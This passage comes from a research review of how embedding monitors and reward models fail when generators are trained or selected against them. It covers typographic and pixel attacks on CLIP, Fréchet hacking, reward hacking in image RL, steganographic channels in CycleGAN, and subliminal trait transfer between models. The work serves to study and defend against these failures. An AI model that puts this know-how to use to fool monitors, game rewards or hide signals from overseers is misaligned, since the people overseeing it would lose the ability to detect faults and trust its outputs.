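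Without stickers, the robot completed 10 of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu used those 59 tasks because, in the rest, the robot's ordinary mistakes would have been hard to distinguish from the sticker's effect. With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%). It took the sticker itself in 37 cases and a knife in front of the sticker in three. It delivered the wrong object in seven of the 40 cases, and in the other 33 it carried the object to the destination but failed to put it down properly.

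The robot also stored CLIP's decision on a map of the home and didn't check it again. In several tasks, it passed the sticker, explored for a few seconds, and then returned to pick it up. In the 19 unsuccessful attempts, the sticker never scored above the threshold, which the researchers attribute to viewing angle, obstruction and image cropping.

The researchers replaced the robot's original object detector, which isn't vulnerable to written words, with CLIP to imitate other designs, and they placed the stickers where they would be seen. The 67.8% is therefore not an estimate for household robots in general. But the study does address the complaint about forced choices. A match required only a CLIP similarity above a fixed threshold, not a choice between "cup" and "note that says cup". A simple monitor uses the same kind of threshold to decide whether something is close enough to normal.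 The stickers scored in the same narrow range as the real targets, so raising the threshold would have excluded both.

### Small changes to many pixels

Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can also move CLIP's embeddings. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort added handwritten labels to small photographs of animals and vehicles. Correct labels raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, but slight pixel changes could still make it choose the wrong category while the correct label was visible. Adding another copy of the correct label restored the right answer, and further pixel changes made CLIP wrong again.

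Fort found these changes with gradients. A gradient shows whether raising or lowering each value in the image slightly would increase the wrong category's score. An attacker changes every value slightly in the direction that increases the score, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the model's answer changes.

Barely visible changes to an image can add up to a large shift in its similarity score because an image has so many values to change. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose that changing any one of them by a barely visible amount shifts the score by one millionth. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, it shifts by about 0.15, which is more than the gap between targets and other objects in the robot study. Random changes would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.0004, so camera noise or ordinary rendering errors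 are unlikely to have the same effect.

The changes appear to affect the embedding itself, not just the choice between two captions. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort found that images altered to match one category also tended to match vaguer, indirect descriptions of it. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) went further, starting with random images and adjusting them to match a caption. With ordinary CLIP, the resulting images scored as highly similar to the caption but looked like noise, while encoders trained to resist such changes yielded recognizable pictures.

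### How each error lets a faulty world through

A monitor can miss a fault because the encoder is too invariant to register it, or because the encoder registers it but is oversensitive to an unrelated detail that offsets it. Suppose the monitor measures how far a world's embedding lies from normal in some direction and raises an alarm at a distance of 1. A blocked doorway that moves the embedding by only 0.1 passes. A missing floor that moves it by 1.5 would normally raise the alarm, but if a sign with a familiar word moves the embedding back by 0.8, the distance falls to 0.7 and the world passes too.

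These errors also differ in how often they would matter without optimization. A fault that the encoder fails to register passes every time it occurs, while one that it registers passes only when a compensating detail happens to be present. If 1% of worlds had a fault of the second kind and 2% independently had a sign that compensated for it, only one world in 5,000 would have both. Training could raise that number quickly, since a generator can add the same sign to any world, and image generators trained against CLIP have learned to write text into their pictures. Faint pixel patterns are much less likely to arise by accident, so they are mainly a concern when the generator's training uses the encoder's gradients.

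The best second encoder therefore depends on the error. If CLIP misses a difference between images, the developer needs an encoder that registers it, as DINOv2 did for the pairs that Tong and colleagues found. An encoder that doesn't connect a written word with the thing it names is needed when words in an image mislead CLIP. DINOv2 should be less prone to this error than SigLIP because it wasn't trained on captions, whereas SigLIP lost accuracy in the same test as CLIP. Developers can also reduce the error in CLIP itself with methods such as Dyslexify, which switches off the parts of the network that pass on written words, but these methods don't eliminate it.

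## What happens when a generator is trained on the measurement itself

An encoder's errors matter most when a generator is trained on the encoder's output, because training then favors anything that improves the score, including content that exploits those errors. Most of the evidence comes from still-image generators, some trained on the Fréchet distance itself and others on reward models that score one image at a time.

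### Turning the Fréchet distance into a training objective

Every term in the Fréchet distance has a gradient, so a generator could in principle train on it directly. The obstacle was the number of images needed to estimate it. An Inception embedding has 2,048 dimensions, but a training batch of 1,024 images can vary in at most 1,023 independent directions, which is too few to estimate the covariance matrix. A reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, and calculating gradients through all of them at every step would take far too much computation.

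Yang and colleagues solved this by estimating the distance from many images while calculating gradients for only a few. Their method, FD-loss, starts with a pretrained generator and keeps two running averages. One is the mean embedding μ, and the other, M, is the average product of each embedding with its own transpose. Each new batch updates them slightly:

μ ← 0.999μ + 0.001μ_batch

M ← 0.999M + 0.001M_batch

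The covariance is then M − μμᵀ, which in one dimension is the average square minus the square of the average. FD-loss uses these estimates to calculate the distance from real photographs. It treats the old part of each average as a constant, so gradients flow only through the current batch.

Training a small generator, pMF-B, on single-batch estimates worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84, while training it with the running averages lowered its FID to 0.81. The largest generator in the same family, pMF-H, reached 0.72. A set of 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set scores 1.68. These scores measure distance from ImageNet's training photographs, so the generated images matched the mean and covariance of the training photographs' embeddings more closely than the validation photographs did.

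### Better images, and scores that overstate them

The images did improve. Yang and colleagues showed 17 people pairs of image grids and collected 2,929 votes on which grid looked better. In all three families of generators, people preferred the version trained with FD-loss to the original. They still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images.

The generators in this vote had been trained on three encoders at once: Inception, SigLIP and a masked autoencoder. The vote didn't include the generator with an FID of 0.72, which had been trained on Inception alone. The researchers thought that training a small generator on Inception improved its images, but didn't necessarily make them better than those of other generators with an FID of 1.0 to 1.5. When they trained the same small generator on SigLIP alone, objects had better structure but FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71, so a monitor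 that relied on FID would have raised a false alarm.

They therefore introduced a score that averages six ratios, one for each of six encoders. Each ratio is the generated images' distance from the training photographs divided by the validation photographs' distance from them, so the validation photographs score exactly 1. The generator with an FID of 0.72 scores 4.86. The version of pMF-H trained on three encoders has a slightly worse FID, 0.77, but a much better score, 1.89. Its ratios for individual encoders show how far the improvement extended beyond the three it was trained on.

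| Encoder | Used in training | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Yes | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| Masked autoencoder | Yes | 6.25 | 0.35 |
| SigLIP | Yes | 15.33 | 2.46 |
| ConvNeXt | No | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | No | 5.43 | 1.74 |
| CLIP | No | 11.68 | 5.77 |

The ratios fell by 66% to 94% for the encoders used in training and by 50% to 68% for the others. Much of the improvement was therefore general, which supports the case for keeping embedding monitors, but it looked larger when measured with the encoders used in training. The generated images were almost three times closer to the training photographs than real validation photographs were when measured with the masked autoencoder, but almost six times farther away when measured with CLIP.

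An average of such ratios is a poor warning signal. CLIP accounts for half of the total here, so if the Inception ratio tripled, the average would rise only from 1.89 to about 2.04. A developer would learn more by reading the six ratios separately.

Yang and colleagues also tried to break the Inception-based scores. They multiplied the usual learning rate by 100 and also optimized Inception Score, which is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the images together cover many categories. The resulting images had unnatural colors and obvious defects. FID still improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the six-encoder average rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

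### Fréchet hacking

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *AdvFD* that the problem also arises in less extreme settings. They call it Fréchet hacking when the distance used in training keeps improving while the images, or their distances under other encoders, stop improving or get worse.

The simplest experiment froze the generator, pMF-B, and optimized a single noise pattern, added to every image, to reduce FID. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, which is better than the 2.72 scored by a clean generator from the same family with three and a half times as many parameters. The experiment proves that visible damage can improve the score, but it doesn't show that a generator in ordinary training would find that damage.

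The second demonstration came from ordinary training. Gao and colleagues trained the generator JiT-B on the Inception distance and also tracked its CLIP distance. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception distance improved by 29.4% while the CLIP distance worsened by 8.5%. This resembles the 2022 curves for language reward models, in which the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked. It is weaker evidence, however, because CLIP has its own errors and can't replace human judgment.

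Training on Inception doesn't always have this effect. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception alone, its distances fell under all six encoders, although CLIP's ratio fell only from 23.30 to 21.07. When they did the same with JiT-B, the six-encoder average rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The JiT-B figures aren't a fair before-and-after comparison, because the original generates each image in 50 steps and the trained version in one. But this difference may help explain the result. Larger changes give training more opportunity to exploit the encoder, and JiT-B had to change much more than pMF-B, which already worked in one step. JiT-B's learning rate was also ten times higher.

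### An encoder that trains against the generator

To prevent Fréchet hacking, Gao and colleagues developed AdvFD, which keeps the three fixed encoders and adds a trainable copy of Inception. One training step updates the generator to reduce the distance between its images and real photographs under all four encoders. Another holds the generator fixed and updates the trainable encoder to increase that distance. The trainable encoder therefore learns to respond to the remaining differences between generated and real images. If the generator began using a noise pattern to reduce the distance, this encoder could learn to detect it.

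Without a further constraint, the encoder has an easy way to cheat. Multiplying all its embeddings by a number c multiplies the Fréchet distance by c², even though the encoder has learned nothing new about the images. AdvFD prevents this by whitening the embeddings. It subtracts the mean embedding μ of the real photographs and rescales by their covariance Σ:

whitened embedding = (embedding − μ)(Σ + εI)^−½

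Here I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, with a mean of 10 for real photographs, a mean of 11 for generated ones, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. The distance is 1, and doubling every embedding raises it to 4. After whitening, the means are half a standard deviation apart whether or not the embeddings are doubled, so the distance stays at 0.25 (ignoring ε). In JiT-B, AdvFD without whitening raised FID from 1.00 to 10.69 and badly damaged the images.

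The next table gives average ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which supplied a training signal. Real validation photographs would score 1.

| Generator | Original | After FD-loss | After AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 15.06 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 10.27 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 9.07 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 7.62 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 6.09 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

AdvFD improved on FD-loss in every row, by 29% to 41% for the JiT generators but only 6% to 7% for these pMF generators. Most of the total improvement came from FD-loss with three fixed encoders. A control experiment added the fourth encoder to JiT-B but kept it frozen. The average was 8.71, slightly worse than with FD-loss alone, so the benefit came from letting the encoder adapt.

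These results are limited to ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels, and Gao and colleagues ran no human study. They don't report repeating the noise experiment against the trainable encoder. The three outside encoders were also not completely independent, because the researchers compared four weights for the new term based partly on these encoders' scores, and their JiT generators use the weight that scored best.

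Like a changing agent, a changing encoder is also hard to use as a monitor, because a new reading may reflect a change in the encoder instead of the worlds. A developer would still need a fixed encoder that is kept out of training.

### Rewards that score one image at a time

Developers of text-to-image generators more often use reward models, which score each picture for its appeal or its match to the prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) was an early example. One of its rewards was a linear function of an image's CLIP embedding, fitted to 176,000 human ratings of beauty. Training on this reward pushed pictures in a single direction through CLIP's embedding space. A generator that had produced natural-looking animals began to make artistic drawings, which is unsurprising because the images people had rated highest were mostly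 artwork.

Another reward used LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, and compared its description with the prompt. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals, so it found a typographic attack by itself. The training method needed only a score for each finished image and no gradients from LLaVA, so hiding an encoder's internal workings isn't enough to protect it.

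In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of training the image generator Janus-Pro with different rewards: HPS, a version of CLIP that predicts which images people prefer; Grounding DINO, which detects objects; ORM, which judges whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS and Grounding DINO together. Training on a single reward raised that reward's score and usually lowered scores that measured something else. HPS led to garish colors, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes with one central object.

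All four setups produced the same kind of fault, which Hong and colleagues call structural artifacts. The images showed people with extra limbs, tennis rackets with impossible shapes, and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images made from the same prompts, one with such a fault and one without, and scored both images with eight reward models.

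| Reward model | Sound image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |

No model was reliable, but they failed in different ways. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, and were right about three-quarters of the time when the scores differed. They are mostly too invariant, so a generator trained on them is penalized little for drawing a third arm. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score, which is computed from CLIP embeddings, scored the faulty image higher in about 60% of pairs, so training on either could encourage such faults. The images in a pair also differ in other ways, so these higher scores may have little to do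 with the faults.

The table also shows why combining HPS with Grounding DINO helped only partly. Together they prevented some of the damage that each caused alone, but neither rewarded the generator much for drawing bodies correctly. To measure these faults, the researchers asked a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts, and automatically refined the question's wording using about 200 labeled examples. The resulting score favored the sound image in 161 of the 202 pairs. When they added it to HPS during training, realism as judged by GPT-4o rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while beauty fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

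A flawed reward can improve a weak generator but make a stronger one worse. Training on HPS raised the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model from 0.36 to 0.45, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 0.55 to 0.47. The smaller model had more obvious problems for the reward to correct. A developer who tests a reward only on a weak generator may therefore get a misleadingly good result.

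### Checks that can only take reward away

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu et al., 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to stop this kind of exploitation. The team trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes between pairs of images and used it to further train FLUX.2, a 32-billion-parameter generator. Used alone, this reward had almost no overall benefit. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the new images won 50.7% of comparisons with the originals, and they matched their prompts less closely as training continued. After the team added checklists of what each prompt asked for and ruled out, the new images won 64.2% of comparisons.

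The researchers then examined 205 cases where this better generator failed and found two recurring problems. It added garbled text nobody had asked for, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also tended toward photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

Ban and colleagues added a check for each problem. For the first, they use a vision-language model to detect whether the image contains meaningless text. For the second, they give the model the new image and one from the original generator, and it picks the one that looks more like a photograph. Excessive realism is hard to judge from one image, and the comparison makes the drift easier to detect. They apply the second check only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style.

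Passing a check earns nothing. If z is an image's preference reward relative to the average, failing a check changes it to

z − max(z, 0)

When an image fails the checks, the veto lowers a reward of 1.2 to 0 and leaves a reward of −0.5 unchanged. The generator therefore can't raise its reward by making images that pass the checks especially well. Adding a bonus for passing instead gave a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. A developer could use an embedding monitor as a veto during training in the same way, though training would still favor faulty images that the monitor misses.

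The checks made the generator better at rendering text but did not raise its overall win rate, which was 64.2% without them and 63.5% with them. Averaging the weights of the two generators gave 66.0%, a small gain with overlapping confidence intervals. On a public leaderboard where people vote without knowing which model made each image, the averaged generator scored 69 points above the original FLUX.2, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Training on an imperfect measurement evidently improved the generator, despite the garbled text.

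The checks have two weaknesses. The researchers could write them only after recognizing the problems in the images, so the checks don't cover exploits that nobody has noticed. The researchers also built the preference reward from Qwen3.6-27B, the same model that performs the checks, so the reward and the checks may miss some of the same faults.

### From still images to interactive worlds

These experiments apply most directly to neural worlds such as Genie 4, because the generator produces pixels and an encoder's gradients can flow back into it. Gradients can't flow back this way into a generator that writes code, so it would have to learn from scores alone, as in the counting example. It would have more difficulty producing a precise noise pattern, but it could still put a sign on a wall.

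Code-writing generators are unlikely to face as much optimization pressure soon as image generators trained with FD-loss or AdvFD. A full run of either method, at 125,000 steps of 1,024 images, generates 128 million images. At Agent World Model's cost of about 57 cents per environment, that many environments would cost $73 million. In the JiT-B experiment, the generator had made about 51 million images by the time CLIP and Inception began to disagree. But Ban and colleagues generated at most 172,800 images before they found garbled text, and that many environments would cost about $98,000. The learned-reward results are therefore the more realistic warning for generators that write code, although nobody knows whether those generators would find exploits at the same rate.

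A generator can also change more in an interactive world than in a still image. A monitor that pools the embeddings of individual frames gives the same score if the frames appear in reverse order, so its score does not push a generator to make doors close or objects fall correctly. A video encoder could respond to motion, but Gao and colleagues say they have not yet tested AdvFD on video.

It is also less clear what a training world should resemble. An image generator can reasonably aim for images close to ImageNet's fixed collection of real photographs, but training worlds have no such fixed target. An encoder trained to find every difference from last month's worlds would penalize useful new tasks along with faults.

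The harm may also be harder to see. People notice a noisy photograph or a third arm at a glance, but inspecting a world may not reveal what an agent will learn from it. Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. The image experiments show that generators exploit measurements, but none measured the effect on a learner, so they don't show how often this would significantly affect an agent.

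A generator of worlds would usually have a second objective, which would block some exploits. In GenEnv's formula with β = 10, a change that makes every task impossible cuts the reward from 1 to 0.08, even if it makes the embeddings look perfectly typical. But a sign that improves the embedding score without affecting the agent doesn't reduce the reward, and neither does the random checker in the earlier example.

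## Whether drift occurs when nobody optimizes against the monitor

A generator can move into an encoder's blind spot even if no one trains it on the encoder's score. This might happen because the developer uses the score to choose among finished worlds, or because another network involved in training has learned much the same features as the encoder. A generator trained only to help its learner might also reach the blind spot by chance. Most of the evidence on these possibilities comes from images and text, not from interactive worlds.

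### Choosing among unchanged images

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested how far FID could fall without any change to the images. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on photographs of faces. They gave each face a weight, computed FID from the weighted mean and covariance of the embeddings, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize FID. They then drew 50,000 faces, using the weights as probabilities. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a breakthrough in image generation.

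The chosen faces were not obviously better, since the 10% with the highest weights and the 10% with the lowest contained similar shares of realistic and visibly flawed faces. The improvement was also much smaller with other encoders. The Fréchet distance fell by 37.0% with ResNet-50, which also learned ImageNet's categories, by 12.7% with SwAV, and by only 4.3% with CLIP. CLIP's distance can change substantially when the images really do. In another comparison, it differed by about 40%, and the better-scoring images were visibly better.

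FID could fall so far because ImageNet has no category for faces. Inception assigns a portrait to whichever category fits best, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", and FID is most sensitive to the parts of the picture that contain those objects. Suppose seat belts appear in 10% of the real photographs and 5% of the generated ones. Drawing the generated seat-belt pictures about twice as often closes the gap without improving the faces. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues matched only how often each category ranked first, FID fell to 4.70 and the CLIP distance fell by 0.7%.

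They use the term "perceptual null space" for changes that move FID but people can't perceive in the results. This is closer to oversensitivity than to a blind spot, but it can still hide a fault. If a fault added three points to FID, this kind of selection could roughly cancel the increase.

A better statistic would not have prevented the problem, since Kernel Inception Distance fell by 87.5% and a version of it that can detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings fell by 88.1%. The weakness therefore lay mainly in what Inception encodes, not in FID's use of only means and covariances.

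The experiment shows how much selection can achieve under stronger pressure than an ordinary filter applies. The researchers optimized the weights directly on FID and drew faces with replacement, so a heavily weighted face could appear several times. Agent World Model's similarity filter exerts much less pressure. But a developer who generated five times as many worlds as needed and kept the subset that best matched last month's collection would be doing something very similar to the experiment.

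### A discriminator that shared the monitor's features

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also describe a case in which nobody used FID for training or selection. Many image generators train against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Projected FastGAN's discriminator is built on EfficientNet, a classifier already trained to recognize ImageNet's categories. This made training faster and greatly lowered FID, but in an earlier study, people judged Projected FastGAN's faces to be worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's.

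To check this, the researchers compared versions of the two generators with similar FID and variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted, and its CLIP distance was much higher, which agreed with human judgment. They believe EfficientNet guided the generator toward reproducing the seat belts and bow ties that Inception responds to. The two networks differ, but both had learned to recognize the same categories.

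This is the clearest known accident of its kind, but the explanation is partly a guess. The two generators differ in design as well as in their discriminators, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of EfficientNet. The researchers also consider FID highly dependable for tracking a single training run. They distrust it mainly for comparing generators with very different designs or training methods.

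A world generator could easily have the same problem. LLaVA, the model whose descriptions served as a reward in the counting example, uses a version of CLIP to encode images. If a developer trained a generator on LLaVA's judgments and monitored it with CLIP, the monitor would share features with the reward even though the monitor's score was never used in training. If the agent also used the same encoder to process images, even a generator trained only on the agent's success would learn what affects that encoder.

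### Images and environments built only to teach

If a generator is trained only to help a learner, nothing in its objective requires its output to look realistic. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) trained an image generator this way. The generator produces labeled images, and a new network trains on them for a few steps and is then tested on real images. Gradients flow back from the test result, through every step of the network's training, to the generator. The learner's design and starting weights varied from round to round so that the images would suit more than one network.

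For handwritten digits, 32 training steps on 4,096 generated images produced more accurate learners than the same number of steps on real images. The generated digits were often recognizable but did not look realistic. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the generated images were unrecognizable, but learners still learned faster from them than from the photographs. The generated images also worked for network designs that the generator had never trained with.

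The experiments didn't include a pretrained encoder, but one would very probably have flagged the CIFAR10 images. Noise-like images can score as typical under CLIP if someone optimizes them for that, but nobody had done so here. Learners did best when the generator also controlled the exact order of its images, and an encoder would have been less help in detecting this because a monitor that pools embeddings ignores order.

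Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to whole environments. In one task, CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The researchers replaced the game with a small network that took the agent's action and returned the next state and a reward. They made 16 slightly altered copies of this network, trained a new agent in each, and tested the agents in the real game. They then shifted the network's parameters toward the copies whose agents scored best, and repeated the process.

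Agents trained in the resulting synthetic environments needed 6,818 steps on average, about 60% fewer than the 16,887 needed by agents trained in the real game. The synthetic environments differed from the real game, which keeps the pole's angle within about 24 degrees and gives the same reward at every step. They had no such limit on the angle, and their rewards varied. Agents trained in one synthetic environment still averaged 199.3 points out of 200 in the real game, even though they met states there that they had rarely seen in training.

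A CartPole state is four numbers, so an image encoder cannot be used, but simple histograms of the states and rewards revealed the shift. The departure from realism apparently helped the agents learn. An alarm based on typicality would have gone off, and a developer who responded by making the environment more like the real game might have removed what made it useful.

The method did not scale easily, since the same 16 copies were too few for harder simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes, as future work, guiding a neural world model with an estimate of the agent's regret. Published tests of a realistic neural world trained only on a learner's progress are therefore hard to find.

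### Text that drifts toward noise

Language models provide more recent evidence, including direct measurements of drift. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained a GPT-2 model to write text for a second GPT-2 model to learn from. Their reward for each batch was

r = sum over x in B of [log p_after(x) − log p_before(x)]

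where B contains text from earlier batches as well as the new one, and p_before and p_after are the probabilities the learner assigns to a text before and after training on the new batch. The reward is high when the new batch helps the learner predict everything generated so far. For comparison, the researchers trained one generator on a learning reward that considered only the latest batch, and another on a reward for predictable text.

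They then measured the samples' perplexity under the original GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each word, so it is high for text the model predicts poorly. The table also gives the share of four-token sequences that repeat within a sample, and how well each learner predicted real web text after training. Before training, the learner's perplexity on that text was 24.7.

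| Source of the text | Perplexity of samples | Repetition | Learner's perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 25.4 | 3.4% | – |
| Generator left unchanged | 63.1 | 1.6% | 26.6 |
| Reward for progress on all batches | 58.2 | 0.7% | 27.4 |
| Reward for progress on the latest batch | 169.7 | 0.2% | 29.0 |
| Reward for predictable text | 5.8 | 46.8% | 32.9 |

The reward based on the latest batch caused an easily measured drift toward noise, while the reward based on all batches left the text about as ordinary as that of an unchanged generator. A reward for learning therefore doesn't always cause visible drift, and a small change in how developers calculate it can make a large difference. The repetitive samples in the last row did the most damage to the learner's performance on web text, but a one-sided monitor that flagged only strange text would have rated them the most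 normal of all.

Visible drift made little difference to other skills. On GLUE, a set of language tests, all the learners trained on generated text averaged between 75.9 and 76.7 after further training on each test, compared with 73.9 for the original model. The models were small, and the differences between generators were about as large as the variation between runs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, trained models on inputs that didn't have to correspond to readable words. They started with the input vectors of ordinary web text and adjusted them so that a training step on them would lower a model's error on reference text as much as possible. With the smallest amount of data, training on the adjusted vectors raised the MATH score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 32.70 to 34.20, while training on the original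 text raised it to 32.96. The model still had to predict the original words, so part of the real text remained, but the inputs could change substantially without losing their value for training.

### The same method with visible and hidden results

The most informative experiments on visibility come from Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. They trained a Llama model to rewrite Wikipedia articles and rewarded it only for what the rewritten text did to a second model trained on it. If Φ is the effect they wanted and w_i is the weight of text i in the second model's training, the reward for that text is

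r_i = ∂Φ/∂w_i, evaluated with every weight at 1

This is the rate at which Φ would rise if the text counted slightly more. The reward had no term for readability and the KL penalty was zero, so nothing required the text to stay ordinary.

One target specified whether each of 42 of GPT-2's output weights should rise or fall during training, so that the pattern of changes would draw the number 67. After GPT-2 had trained on 96 batches of 1,024 articles rewritten by the best generator, all 42 weights had moved in the specified directions. The rewrites were still coherent versions of Wikipedia articles, and nobody reading them would have guessed their effect on the weights.

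Other targets changed the text in obvious ways. When the target was smaller output weights overall, the articles turned into strings of unrelated words. When it was better prediction of Spanish stories, the generator began writing stories and then switched to Spanish, although its instructions never mentioned the language. When the target was a particular 32-character code, the generator learned to print the code.

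Thrush and colleagues didn't run an embedding monitor on this text. A monitor would almost certainly have detected the gibberish, the Spanish and the code, but would probably have missed the rewrites that drew the 67. The 67 was also the least consequential change, since slightly altering 42 of a model's more than 100 million weights need not affect its behavior, and the paper reports no such effect. Still, the generator reached its target without any reward for hiding what it was doing.

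Developers have begun using similar rewards to train useful skills. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a self-play system that rewards a problem writer when the solver's gradient on a new problem agrees with its gradient on a reference set. The system also verifies the solutions, so its problems can't drift into nonsense as easily as the rewritten articles could.

### A photograph hidden in a map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found hidden content that did carry a large amount of information. CycleGAN trains two image generators together. In their experiment, generator F turned an aerial photograph into a map, and generator G turned the map back into a photograph. Discriminators pushed the maps and photographs to look real, while another part of the objective penalized

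‖G(F(x)) − x‖

which is the difference between the original photograph x and the one recovered from its map.

These demands conflict, because a normal map leaves out details such as the color of a roof. The system stored those details in the map as a faint pattern of fine noise. In one example, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed only solid gray there. Random noise with an amplitude of about 3/256 of the brightness range ruined the recovery almost completely, as did JPEG compression. Adding a faint pattern to almost any map could also make G produce any chosen photograph.

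The training objective rewarded a hidden channel, though no one had asked for one. As training continued, G became more sensitive to the hidden patterns, so the two networks were in effect cooperating. Chu and colleagues did not run a pretrained encoder on the maps. A typical one would probably register little, since it usually shrinks an image first, which weakens fine noise.

A generator and an agent could develop a similar channel, but only if both were rewarded for the agent's success. For example, a generated room might contain a faint pattern that marks the correct door, and the agent might learn to follow the pattern instead of searching. Training would favor such patterns less if the generator were rewarded only for keeping the agent's success rate at 50%. No one appears to have demonstrated this kind of channel in a generated world. A developer could disrupt it fairly easily by compressing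 or blurring the frames before the agent sees them.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the text equivalent, and it requires no objective that rewards hiding. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on 10,000 of them. The student's training data does not include the instruction, but the student may still start to name the animal more often.

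Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer of a trait from teacher to student depends on both starting from the same pretrained network, or base model. When they do, a small training step toward the teacher's outputs tends to make the student resemble the teacher in other ways too. A student with a different base model learns the number lists without the trait.

A later paper, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), identified part of the mechanism. It reports that adding a single direction to the teacher's internal activity was enough to pass on a preference for cats. Students trained on the numbers the teacher then generated mentioned cats about 20 times as often as the original model. Removing that direction's influence from the training data prevented the effect.

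The effect is also unreliable. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two Llama models barely changed when trained this way. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged.

There is no obvious reason an ordinary text encoder would separate one teacher's numbers from another's, but the numbers contain information that a method designed to find it can recover. In the experiments on text optimization, researchers recovered the approximate wording of the teacher's instruction from the numbers, even for datasets that had not changed the student. A developer who suspected such a trait could therefore search for it, but would need to do more than measure distances between embeddings.

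The result matters for generated worlds because self-play systems often start the generator and the learner from the same model. But the students in these experiments learned to reproduce the teacher's text, while an agent in reinforcement learning learns from rewards for its own actions. The risk is clearest when the generator also writes example solutions for the agent to imitate, and the result is only an analogy for agents that just act in the generated worlds.

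### What keeps drift visible

Defenders of embedding monitors expect most drift that isn't aimed at the monitor to be detectable, and the teaching experiments largely support them. When nothing constrained how the output looked, training for a learner usually changed it in ways that a person or a simple statistic could detect. The drawing of the 67 is an exception, perhaps because the target required so little.

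In the map experiment, discriminators kept the maps realistic, and in the number experiment, a filter removed everything except numbers. These constraints on the visible output kept it looking normal but still allowed changes that could not be seen, as in the example with clutter and checker errors.

Drift can also make output look more typical. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that models writing their own tasks tend to produce clean, familiar ones and too few that are rare but demanding. An alarm for unusual worlds would go off less often as this happened, so a developer would also need to track how varied the output is.

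There is strong evidence that selection can distort a score, and Projected FastGAN makes accidental distortion through shared features likely. No one has demonstrated anything comparable for a world generator that trains only on its learner's progress. But such a generator would usually have other constraints. GenEnv's KL penalty, for example, discourages the drift that a monitor could catch most easily, so any harmful changes that remain are more likely to be small.

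## How agents exploit errors in the worlds that train them

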